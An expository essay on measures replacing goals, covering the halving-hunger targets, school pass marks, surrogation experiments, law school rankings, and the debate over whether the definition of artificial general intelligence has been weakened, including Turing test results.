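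All three versions promise to halve something by 2015, but population growth makes the second and third much easier to meet. If the proportion of hungry people halves while the population grows by 40%, the number of hungry people falls by only 30% (0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7). If the population doubles, the proportion can halve without the number falling at all.

Moving the starting date back also matters, because it counts progress that has already happened. Suppose a region has 1,000 people in 1990, 300 of them hungry. By 2000 it has 1,200 people, 270 of them hungry, and by 2015 it will have 1,400 people.

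| Promise made in 2000 | Hungry people allowed in 2015 | Cut from the 2000 level |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the number | 135 | 50% |
| Halve the proportion, starting from 2000 | 158 | 42% |
| Halve the proportion, starting from 1990 | 210 | 22% |

In *The First United Nations Millennium Development Goal* (2004), the philosopher Thomas Pogge calculated that the final version of the goal required the number of people in extreme poverty to fall by only 19% between 2000 and 2015, whereas the Rome approach would have required 50%. He estimated that poverty was causing about 18 million deaths a year. He thought governments had quietly shrunk their promise while still describing it as halving poverty.

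The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN agency that estimates hunger, continued to report against both targets. Its final assessment, in 2015, used the same estimates for both and measured change from 1990–92. In developing regions, the proportion of undernourished people had fallen by 45%, from 23.3% to 12.9%, close to the Millennium target. The number had fallen by only 21%, from 991 million to 780 million, and was about 285 million above the Rome target. Because the population of these regions had grown by about 42%, meeting the Millennium target would still have left some 700 million people undernourished, compared with just under 500 million under the Rome target.

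There is a good case for using proportions, because they reflect how likely a person is to go hungry. If a country's population doubles and the number of hungry people stays the same, its farmers and government are feeding many more people than before, but the country is no closer to a target based on numbers. Such a target is also hardest to meet for the fastest-growing countries, which are often the poorest. The population of sub-Saharan Africa nearly doubled between 1990 and 2015, so halving the number of hungry people there would have meant cutting the proportion by about three-quarters.

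Pogge's side can answer that each hungry person has a complaint, which the birth of well-fed people does nothing to reduce. If 300 people are hungry and 400 well-fed people are born, the proportion who are hungry falls but nobody has been helped. This is a disagreement about what governments should care about, and no estimate of hunger can resolve it. Changing the starting date, however, only reduces what remains to be done, by counting progress made before the promise, and doesn't express a different view of hunger.

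FAO's estimate of the trend in world hunger reversed when it adopted a new method in 2012. In 2009 it had put the number of undernourished people at just over a billion, up from about 840 million in 1990–92. The revised series showed a fall from about a billion in 1990–92 to about 870 million in 2010–12. FAO recalculated the earlier years with the new method, which kept the series comparable. If it had published only the new figure for 2012 beside the old one for 1990, nobody could have told whether hunger had changed or only the method. Pogge and other critics also objected to FAO's definition of undernourishment, which counted only people who went without enough calories for a fairly inactive life over a long period.

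### How open the changes were

None of these cases is fully an open revision, in which whoever changes the standard states both the reason and what is lost. Some come much closer than others.

The move from numbers to proportions was public, since the word "proportion" was in the declaration, and its defenders had a respectable reason for it. But readers could learn that the new target required less than governments had promised four years earlier only by finding the old text and doing the arithmetic. The change of starting date was worse, because it appeared in the officials' later plan and not in what heads of government had agreed. All three versions kept the word "halve", which made it easy to miss that the target had been weakened.

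Most American states announced their new pass marks and gave reasons, with Oklahoma in 2024 the clear exception. But they usually didn't say what information the change would lose. Wisconsin's department told people not to compare its 2024 results with earlier years, which was sound advice but left parents unable to tell whether schools had improved. Drift is even harder to disclose because no official decides on it. The Texas state test, for example, became a worse guide to reading without anyone having to approve a change.

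States could often supply the missing statement with little effort. If a state keeps the same test and changes only the mark, it can count this year's passes under both marks and publish both figures. If it also replaces the test, it can give both the old and new tests to a sample of pupils. The earlier it does this the better, because once it has stopped using the old test, only an outside measure such as NAEP can show how far the standard has moved. That comparison also depends on continued funding. The US Department of Education dismissed nearly all of NCES's staff in 2025. The agency still published its comparison of the 2022 standards in February 2026, but the pass marks in it were by then four years old.

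## Do people lose the goal, or only follow the reward?

A state official who lowers a pass mark to spare schools from sanctions may know that the new figures make her schools look better than they are, and prefer them anyway. Or she may have worked with pass rates for so long that she now thinks of reading only as a pass rate. The published scores would look the same in either case.

### What should happen when the reward stops

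If the ministry stops tying school budgets to its test, a teacher who drilled pupils only to protect the budget should stop drilling, while one who has lost sight of reading as the goal will probably continue. A teacher can lose sight of that goal in two ways, and a free reading check that affects nobody's pay or funding would help tell them apart.

One teacher may still want her pupils to read but trust the test too much as a measure of whether they can. Another may now want only that they pass, which would be complete goal substitution.

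| What happens | Teacher who follows the reward | Teacher who overrates the test | Teacher who wants only passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets stop depending on passes | Stops drilling | Keeps drilling | Keeps drilling |
| The ministry offers a free reading check | Uses it | Sees little need for it | Considers it irrelevant |
| The check finds pupils who passed but can't read | Suspected as much | Is surprised, and changes her teaching | Sees no problem |

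Real teachers will often partly lose sight of the goal and partly just follow the reward. A teacher with a cupboard full of practice papers may also keep using them out of habit for a year after the budget rule has gone. So drilling that continues after the reward ends is evidence, but not proof, that she has lost sight of the goal.

Much of the experimental evidence comes from accounting, where researchers call mistaking a measure for the goal *surrogation*. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) introduced the word for managers who "act as though the measures were the construct of interest". This definition also fits someone who fully understands a measure's faults but wants a bonus, since they will act the same way.

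Later writers have applied the term "surrogation" to cases that look much more like plain self-interest. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, gives the example of lecturers who raise students' grades late in the term to get better teaching evaluations. These lecturers presumably know that their teaching hasn't improved. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* presents surrogation as an unconscious bias and cites the American bank Wells Fargo, which judged its success by accounts per customer and ended up with 3.5 million accounts that no customer had authorised. Executives who saw only the totals might have mistaken them for good service, but an employee who opened an account behind a customer's back could hardly have done so.

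### Measures with and without pay

Choi and colleagues ran two experiments on how a firm's choice of pay scheme affects surrogation. They paid some participants based on a single measure of a strategic aim and others based on several measures of the same aim. A company that wants satisfied customers might, for instance, pay its managers based on a survey score alone, or on that score plus complaints and repeat purchases. Surrogation was more common when pay depended on one measure.

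They had predicted this from *attribute substitution*, an idea that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick set out in 2002. People who face a hard question often answer an easier, related one without noticing. Someone who wonders whether a politician would govern well may instead judge whether he speaks confidently. This is most likely when the easier answer comes readily to mind and nothing prompts the person to check it. A manager who asks herself whether customers are satisfied has the survey score in front of her, and answers with that. If she has three measures that disagree, she has a reason to remember that none of them is satisfaction itself.

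The pattern Choi and colleagues found fits this account, but people who only follow rewards could produce it too. A manager whose whole bonus depends on one number will push that number, and if the bonus depends on three, she will spread her effort. Akinyele's experiment shows how large an effect pay can have but doesn't settle the question. He asked 80 people recruited online to imagine managing a city's water treatment plant and having to cut its costs. A consultant offered nine cheaper treatments. All kept the water within acceptable limits but might reduce its quality, and poorer water can seriously harm people who are very old, very young or ill. Half the participants received a fixed sum worth $5 on top of a small fee. The other half received 20% of the savings, converted from an invented currency.

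Akinyele had participants choose on a scale from 1 to 9 and counted higher choices as more surrogation. The average was 4.56 for participants on fixed pay and 6.98 for those who received a share of the savings. The difference is about one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. But participants with a share of the savings earned more by saving more, so they might have understood the risk to the city's imaginary residents as well as those on fixed pay did, and accepted it for the money.

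Akinyele also varied how the scenario described the organisation's culture. Half the participants read that the city council was rigid and pursued savings regardless of the consultant's warnings, and half read that it was flexible and took warnings into account. The averages were 6.03 for the rigid council and 5.58 for the flexible one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence that culture doesn't matter, because an experiment with 80 people would miss a real difference of one point about half the time.

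In a cleaner test, *Surrogation* (2018) predicted and found that a measure's mere presence was enough to make managers surrogate, even when nobody's pay depended on it. It also found evidence that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the aim apart. *Surrogation Fundamentals* (Black, Meservy and colleagues, 2022) is probably a later version of the same work, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

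If people only followed rewards, a measure without a reward should have had no effect. But approval is also a reward, so the reward explanation could still hold. When a firm prints a number beside its strategy, a sensible employee may guess that the firm wants the number to rise, and may try to please whoever chose it. Participants in an experiment may get the same impression when the experimenter shows them a number.

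### What a brain scan can add

If surrogation comes from answering an easier question, people should find measures easier to think about than strategies. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, published in 2024, looked for signs of this in the brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow to estimate which parts of the brain are more active. Some regions respond more strongly to concrete words such as "hammer", and others to abstract words such as "justice". Phrases describing measures produced more activity than phrases describing strategies in the regions that respond more to concrete words, and less in those that respond more to abstract words. So people seem to process measures as relatively concrete, as one would expect from attribute substitution.

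The researchers also found that more brain activity and slower responses went with less surrogation. They took this as confirmation that greater mental involvement can reduce surrogation, but a correlation can't establish that. People who already distinguish the strategy from the measure might take longer because they have more to weigh. A scan also can't show whether someone who answers quickly has forgotten the strategy or decided it isn't worth worrying about.

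### Chess players and their boss

*Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting* (Bentley, 2019) reports the most direct test of the two explanations. Bentley asked experienced chess players to bet on who would win games already in progress, rewarded them for following a poor measure, and then took the reward away. Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!* describes the procedure in detail.

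Chess suited the purpose because it has both a crude measure, the material count, and a better one, a chess program's score. The material count compares only the pieces each side has left, while the program's score also takes account of their position. In one of the games, a side led by 4 in material and by 4.34 on the program's score. In another, material was level, but the program gave one side a lead of 4.36 because of its strong position. An experienced player should bet about the same amount on the leader in both games. Bentley therefore measured bias as the average bet on games with a material lead minus the average bet on games with a positional lead.

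The experiment had three phases, with ten boards in each:

1. The players bet for themselves.
2. They bet on behalf of a boss, who compared four players at a time and divided a bonus among them. The boss saw the bets and the material counts, but not the boards, the program's scores or the results.
3. They bet for themselves again.

Everyone wrote a few sentences explaining each bet. In one group, the boss read these explanations during the second phase, and in the other he did not.

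Players whose boss couldn't read their explanations became more biased towards material in the second phase, because a large bet on a side with no extra pieces would look foolish to a boss who saw only the material count. In the third phase the boss was gone and only their own winnings were at stake. Players who had only been humouring the boss should then have gone back to betting as before, but on average the players kept favouring material leads and neglecting position, although betting on the whole position would have paid better. Players whose boss had read their explanations showed little change in any phase.

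In this experiment, both explanations seem right at different times. The bias began as a response to the reward and outlasted it. Strategic Finance suggests that people come to believe in the distortion they have been practising. If so, employees whose organisation pays for a poor measure may gradually lose their ability to see its flaws.

The players still wanted to win their bets in the third phase, as they had in the first, but they had started to overrate material as a guide to who would win. They were like the teacher who overrates the test, not the one who wants only passes. Losing money could correct such a player, provided he noticed why he was losing it.

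Habit or a wish to be consistent might also explain the results of the third phase, because it directly followed the second. The experiment did not test whether the bias would have lasted a week. Practice alone is an unlikely explanation, because both groups placed the same number of bets. When they later bet for themselves, the players who had explained themselves to the boss also wrote more about features that the material count omits, so the two groups seem to have differed in what they noticed about the boards.

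### Law schools and their rankings

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely remove a reward and watch what people do, but they can compare people who face the same measure with different amounts at stake. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder did something close to this in *Engines of Anxiety*, a study of *U.S. News & World Report*'s rankings of American law schools. Nguyen uses the book as his main case study of value capture.

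According to Espeland and Sauder, no one ranked law schools before the magazine did. Applicants often chose a school by reading about its mission, talking to people or visiting. Some schools specialised in academic research, some in corporate law, and some in social activism or serving disadvantaged communities nearby. An applicant who compared them had to think about what kind of lawyer she wanted to be.

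The rankings put all the schools on one list and gave the most weight to new students' grades and admission test scores and to graduates' employment rate. A school that kept pursuing a mission the formula didn't measure usually fell in the rankings, and its donations and appeal to students then dropped steeply. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools gave up their original missions and reorganised their admissions and teaching around the formula.

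The administrators could have acted as they did without being confused about their goals. A dean could believe that the legal clinic for poor tenants was the best thing the school did and still cut it to stop donors leaving. Nguyen accepts that the administrators' values may not have changed, and bases his argument on the applicants. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among people applying to law school and found that a majority seemed to care about rank directly. These applicants assumed that the aim was to get into the "best" school and that the rankings determined which school that was.

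This is suggestive, but some applicants had a practical reason to care about rank, because employers look at the rankings too. An applicant who believes a high rank leads to a good job will write much the same posts as one who wants the rank for itself. People who discuss law schools online may also be unusually interested in rankings. A better test would offer applicants two schools with the same job prospects, one ranked lower but better suited to what they wanted to do. Anyone who still chose the higher-ranked school, and wasn't after prestige, would be treating rank as the standard.

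Many applicants may also have adopted the ranking before they had a goal for it to replace. No experiment on surrogation covers this kind of capture, because participants in those experiments are given a goal at the start.

### When the measure changes what it measures

Schools that dropped their missions are the best candidate so far for a case where a measure changed the property it was measuring. The ranking became a more accurate guide to these schools because they lost something it never measured. Suppose an applicant wants to represent poor tenants. Before the rankings, a school that would later rank 90th might have suited her much better than one that would rank 40th, because it ran a busy clinic for those tenants. A list that put the other school first would have been wrong for her. Once the lower-ranked school has closed its clinic to improve its position, that list is right, because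 neither school offers what she wanted and the other has better-qualified students.

The ranking may now track the property better than it used to, so this isn't drift, in which a measure gets worse at tracking it. It isn't a redefinition either, because it could have happened without anyone changing what they meant by "a good law school", although many people may have done so. Someone who checked the ranking against what schools now offer would find fewer errors than before and miss the loss. To see it, they would need records of what the schools used to do, or a clear idea of what a tenant's lawyer needs to learn.

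João's claim that nothing remains to be measured is closer to the truth here than it was for reading or hunger, but it still goes too far. Tenants still need lawyers, and anyone can count the graduates who go on to represent them. Schools that train them well have become scarce. A school could open a new clinic, though it would have to find the money and staff and accept a fall in the rankings. That is harder than restoring a pass mark, which a state can do by passing a rule. After years of hiring and admitting people to suit a formula, a law school can't recover its earlier character just by deciding to.

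### A ranking with no prize

Governments competed over the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines figures on life expectancy, education and income, even though they had no donors to lose. This is a rough national parallel to the 2018 finding that a measure can replace a goal even when no pay depends on it. It also comes close to the test of offering a better measure, because governments largely ignored the long report, which covered quality of life much more fully than the ranking did.

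Ignoring a long report is weak evidence by itself, since ministers ignore most long reports. Prestige is also a more serious rival explanation here than in an experiment. A finance minister whose country drops below its neighbour will face questions from journalists, and voters may punish him.

The explanations differ most in how governments would make decisions the public doesn't see. A government that wants prestige would probably pay attention to its rank when new figures come out, and otherwise plan its hospitals and schools by the best evidence. A government that takes the index for quality of life would probably also use it in internal decisions, and neglect problems the index omits even when they would be cheap to fix. Nguyen reports something similar on a small scale in university departments, where a group may agree that it cares most about fostering curiosity and then make its daily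 decisions by whatever clear metrics are available. Competition over a published rank is not enough to show that governments were captured, but evidence like Nguyen's from inside ministries would strengthen the case.

Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that people sometimes overrate a measure without being paid to, and that a reward can cause them to keep overrating it after the reward ends. They offer little support for the stronger idea that people stop wanting the property it tracks. That might have happened in the field cases, but the researchers couldn't take away the money or the prestige to check.

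### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Ending pay based on the measure should work on people who only follow rewards, and Akinyele's results suggest that the effect can be large. But some of the problem will remain if a measure can mislead people without pay and a bias can outlast the reward that produced it. Paying on several measures is less drastic, and the 2012 experiments support it, though it doesn't help with anything that all the measures omit. Wells Fargo now uses a range of customer measures instead of one, according to NC State ERM Initiative's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*.

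Bentley's results favour letting people explain themselves. Both groups of players wrote explanations, so the protection came from knowing that the person handing out the bonus would read them, even though he couldn't verify them. Strategic Finance describes a similar case at an IT help desk that judged technicians by the number of requests they closed per shift. The technicians picked the easy requests and left hard ones waiting, sometimes for weeks. Once they could send in short reports saying they had spent the day on a difficult problem, they no longer felt the need to pick the easy ones. This case is only an illustration, since it has no comparison group.

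What people have to justify also affects their judgment. In *Performance evaluation criteria and information processing in complex decision making* (2026), He, Kuang and colleagues asked people to estimate a subsidiary company's profits and recommend how much to invest in it. Some knew they would be judged on how well they justified their procedure, and others on how well they justified their recommendation in terms of the organisation's objectives. Those who had to justify their procedure gave higher estimates when the same financial figures appeared as large numbers in small units, such as 5,000 thousand instead of 5 million. Those who had to refer to the organisation's objectives showed no significant difference.

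In a second experiment, the subsidiary's net income was always the same, but it came from either lasting or temporary sources. Participants who had to refer to the organisation's objectives distinguished more sharply between the two. He and colleagues studied attention to conspicuous figures, which is related but not identical to surrogation. Their results still suggest a limit to Bentley's remedy, because a report on whether an employee followed the right steps may keep her attention on the wrong things.

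A different approach is to involve people in setting the aim. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers surrogated less when they had chosen the strategy themselves. To their surprise, they found no such benefit when managers deliberated about the strategy without choosing it. This is some evidence against the view that surrogation is mainly a failure to think hard enough, since deliberation should then have helped. Perhaps people keep sight of an aim because they chose it rather than because they analysed it. The experiment might also have been too small or too brief to detect a modest benefit from deliberation.

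Choi and colleagues concluded that making the actual choice appears to be necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. "Necessary" is too strong, because players who could explain their bets to the boss in Bentley's study avoided the added bias without making such a choice. Giving people the choice is also a limited remedy, because most employees of a large organisation, and nearly all teachers in a national school system, work towards aims that somebody else chose.

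Employees might instead have a say over the measures. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), by Mandy Cheng, Linda Chang and Kelly Wang, tested this in an experiment on decisions about investing in new products. It compared flexible measurement systems, in which managers may adapt the measures, with inflexible ones, in business environments that changed more or less quickly. For example, a car maker that counts new features in each model might let its managers add a measure of after-sales service when customers begin to ask for it. Flexibility reduced surrogation significantly when the environment was changing quickly and when choosing one investment meant giving up another. The researchers explain this by arguing that inviting managers to question a measure reminds them that it differs from the strategy.

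Letting managers choose their measures could backfire with those who never confused the measure with the goal. A manager who wants a bonus can choose measures that are easy to raise. The experiment supports this freedom for managers who have lost sight of the goal, but gives less reason to extend it to people who stand to gain from changing the measures.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from interviews with managers at two medical device companies, which Breda Sweeney and Patricia Martyn summarise in FM magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics* (2026). One company opened its formal events with its mission and showed videos of patients whose lives its products had changed. Its managers described a defect as a danger to somebody's mother or brother, and lower costs as a way to reach people who couldn't yet afford treatment. At the other company,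 managers felt little connection to the corporate mission and saw their targets as a way to keep jobs in the area. Both groups saw a purpose beyond the numbers, but only the first group shared the purpose their company had chosen. Interviews can show how managers talk about targets, but not whether they make better decisions than managers elsewhere.

Most of these remedies rest on one or two experiments with short, artificial tasks, and Tayler was an author of several of the papers. Other teams have found related effects with different tasks, but nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2012 experiments. Management advice already goes beyond this evidence. In 2019, Tayler and Michael Harris recommended in the *Harvard Business Review* that companies involve employees in strategy, loosen the link between pay and metrics, and use several metrics at once. Michael Schrage,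 a research fellow at MIT, called the backlash against metrics "wildly and measurably misplaced" (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Michael Schrage Defends Metrics-based Leadership*, 2019). The experiments don't settle that dispute, because they show that measures can distort decisions but not that managers would decide better without any.

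## Has artificial general intelligence been redefined to fit the machines?

João gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) as one of his two examples of a goal that people have replaced with something weaker. The term loosely means a machine with the mental range of a person, unlike a program that only plays chess or only translates. In 2026, four academics wrote in the journal *Nature* that existing AI systems already have general intelligence, and three critics replied that such claims depend on changing what the term means.

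When American states changed their pass marks, NAEP's fixed scale showed how far the marks had moved. Nobody has kept a scale like that for AGI, so anyone who suspects that the standard has been weakened has to compare the definitions directly. A useful way to do this is to ask what a machine would have to get wrong to fail each one.

### What counts as failing

After surveying some 70 definitions of intelligence, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed that it measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula for the intelligence of an agent π:

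Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. An environment can be a game, a maze or anything else that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave the simple ones more weight because an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen.

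Suppose a guessing game takes 3 bits to describe and chess takes 10. Their weights are then 1/8 and 1/1,024. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, earns the full reward at chess and nothing at guessing, so it scores about 0.001. A crude program that learns from its rewards might earn half the reward at guessing and nothing at chess, so it scores 0.0625, 64 times as much. Legg and Hutter rank such programs in the same order. They write that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

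No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate a real system's exact score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real systems directly. The formula also ranks agents without setting a score above which an agent counts as generally intelligent.

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. By this definition, a system is not AGI if people still do most paid work better than it does, or if it needs close direction.

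A contract needs a precise definition of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, reportedly treated AGI as a system that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *A Definition of AGI* that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. Conversely, a machine that could do everything a person can might earn little if competitors sold the same thing cheaply.

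The figure made more sense as a contract term than as a definition, because both companies could check it. Microsoft's special access to OpenAI's technology was to last until AGI arrived, which gave OpenAI a reason to want an easy standard and Microsoft a reason to want a hard one. The two companies revised their agreement in October 2025. If OpenAI now declares that it has reached AGI, a panel of experts must verify the claim. Microsoft would also lose less from such a declaration, because it has rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that come after AGI.

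Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a definition of AGI that anyone could check. They defined it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they took ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results, and made each worth 10% of the total score. A score of 100% means AGI. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that this list replaced the vague "wide range" of tasks in a 2023 definition from Google DeepMind.

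By this count, GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 7 out of 10 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, up from zero for GPT-4. But both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and retrieval of stored knowledge and speed did not improve, so the 30-point gain came entirely from the other seven abilities.

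*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the ten marks lets strengths hide a weakness. Multiplying them instead would give GPT-5 a zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could reach 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. They also explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered all ten areas, which is more than a college degree implies. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short, so the test is stricter than the definition it is meant to spell out.

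In the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) claim that AGI has arrived. They look for broad, flexible competence of the kind individual people have.

| Definition | What counts as failing | Would an ordinary adult pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Nothing, because there is no pass mark | Does not apply |
| OpenAI's charter | Needing close direction, or doing most paid work worse than people do | No |
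| Reported Microsoft contract | Being unable to generate $100 billion in profit | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Falling short in any of ten abilities | Often not |
| Chen and colleagues | Lacking the breadth or depth of an ordinary person | Yes |

### A standard that people can meet

Chen and colleagues base their argument on the last column. No human knows everything or can do every mental task, so they see no reason to demand that of a machine. Erika Johnson of their university reports that they think people in the debate often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

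They don't offer an exact threshold for general intelligence, but they consider three levels of evidence for cases between people, who clearly have it, and pocket calculators, which clearly lack it. The lowest level requires basic literacy and the ability to hold an adequate conversation. The middle, expert level requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. In their view, the best large language models, the text-predicting systems behind products like ChatGPT, have reached the first two levels. People credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, judging only from behaviour.

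Chen and colleagues answer many objections by pointing to a person, or an imagined mind, with the same shortcoming. They compare language models' confident falsehoods to people's false memories. In reply to the objection that models have no bodies, they cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They say the Oracle of Delphi, like a model, acted only when given a task. Models also need far more examples than a child to learn something, to which they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. They also complain that sceptics ask for something harder after each success.

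They are right that a definition of human-level intelligence is odd if most humans fail it. But considering the models' weaknesses one at a time makes the case for the models look better than it is, because each weakness occurs in some person but nobody has all of them. Hawking couldn't move, but he could remember last week and choose his own problems. A patient with amnesia can't form new memories, but she gets up in the morning without being told to.

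In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, the philosopher Daniel Story argues that Chen and colleagues shift their definition within a single article. They begin with a common one, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". When critics say that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, Chen and colleagues call this a bias towards humans, although their opening definition was explicitly about humans. If Story is right, they weaken the definition slightly, because a mind that could only talk by radio would fail the opening version and pass the later one. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, makes a related objection that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

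Other critics deny that behaviour is enough to show intelligence. In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to everything anyone could type. It would pass any test conducted by keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. He admits that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but he thinks the example proves that how a system produces its answers matters.

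*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a short reply in *Nature*, goes further. Vannacci argues that language models are known to work by statistical prediction, which explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. To establish AGI, someone would need evidence that the known mechanism can't fully account for what the system does. He allows that AGI is possible in principle, but it is hard to see how any machine that works as designed could meet this condition. By the same rule, people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

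### The charge of redefinition

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence that carries over to unfamiliar situations. They write that some people have recently weakened the term by equating it with success on benchmarks or with the ability to do economically useful work. They see no evidence that any system has met the original standard. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, is also one of Hendrycks's co-authors.

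Much of their evidence concerns a different problem, metric drift. They say developers increasingly train systems on the benchmarks or very similar material, and that the systems then do worse in real settings that differ only slightly from the tests. In one set of medical tests, models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions. Metric drift could happen even if everyone still meant by AGI what they meant in 2007, and it would be a reason to distrust the scores under any definition.

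Quattrociocchi and colleagues' argument about definitions depends more on the claim that similar behaviour can have very different causes. In 1964 the psychologists Herrnstein and Loveland reported training pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could then sort photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a warning, because sorting the pictures correctly doesn't show that a pigeon can reason flexibly or use what it has learned elsewhere. Herrnstein and Loveland interpreted the result more generously, titling their paper *Complex visual concept in the pigeon*.

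The pigeons show that an animal can generalise within one task without being able to do much else. They are a weaker objection to Chen and colleagues, who rely on how many different things language models can do, because the pigeons have no comparable range of abilities.

In a more relevant recent study, researchers asked people and language models to judge the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people. But when a source was controversial and the evidence was mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, citing missing corroboration or the possible consequences of being wrong. The models tended to give confident verdicts in the same cases, even when the material they were given included explicit warnings about the uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that the models were judging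 in a different way from people, and that the matching answers had hidden this.

But confidence is also behaviour, so a test that scored how sure the models were, as well as what they concluded, would have revealed the difference. Chen and colleagues could therefore accept the whole finding and add caution to the list of things models do badly. To show that behaviour can never be enough, the critics would need to find a difference in how models think that no broader test could detect, and explain why it mattered.

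Their account of the history is also weaker than it looks. They name Legg and Hutter as a source of the original standard, and Legg and Hutter's formula does support them on generality, because a system that succeeds only on a fixed list of tasks scores badly. But the formula depends entirely on behaviour and sets no conditions on what goes on inside the agent. It also has no pass mark, so no system can have met or missed it.

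Economic definitions of AGI go back to the term's early years. Mark Gubrud, the physicist who introduced it in 1997, meant machines that could replace human intelligence in industrial and military operations. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote in 2005 that systems with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid for. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also use economic evidence when it supports their argument, citing an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That figure depends on how quickly firms adopt new tools as well as on how capable the tools are.

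### Three pass marks for the Turing test

Changes to the imitation game are easier to see because the original text can be compared with later versions. Turing asked whether a machine could fool the interrogator as often as a man could. In the same paper, he predicted that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions.

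The organisers of a 2014 event at the Royal Society in London used that forecast as a pass mark. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd English and the gaps in its knowledge. It convinced a third of the judges that it was human, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use Goostman as their example of a system that exploits superficial cues and gullible judges. The organisers had also lowered the standard, because Turing never said that fooling 30% of people would answer his question, and a machine that two out of three judges can identify is still fairly easy to tell from a person.

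In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego reported a test in which each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine and had to say which was the person. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time, where guessing would have produced 50%. This result exceeds Turing's own threshold as well as the organisers' lower one. It also casts doubt on the test, because a machine can't be more human than a human, so judges who choose it over a real person that often must be looking for the wrong signs.

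By then few people treated the game as the standard for machine intelligence, and Scientific American notes that the achievement barely made the news. To the sceptics' opponents, this looks like changing the standard after a machine had met it. Whether it was depends on what each sceptic had said beforehand. Marcus, at least, rejected the test before a machine passed it: he and two colleagues published a paper on the need to go beyond the Turing test in 2016, nine years before GPT-4.5.

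### Raising the bar

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines meet the old definition, in order to keep something uniquely human. Chess counted as a sign of thinking until Deep Blue won, and then mattered much less in discussions of intelligence. But Legg and Hutter's point about changed rules gives a better reason than pride for demoting chess. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play superbly without being able to do anything else, which meant that chess was a poor measure of what people had been interested in all along.

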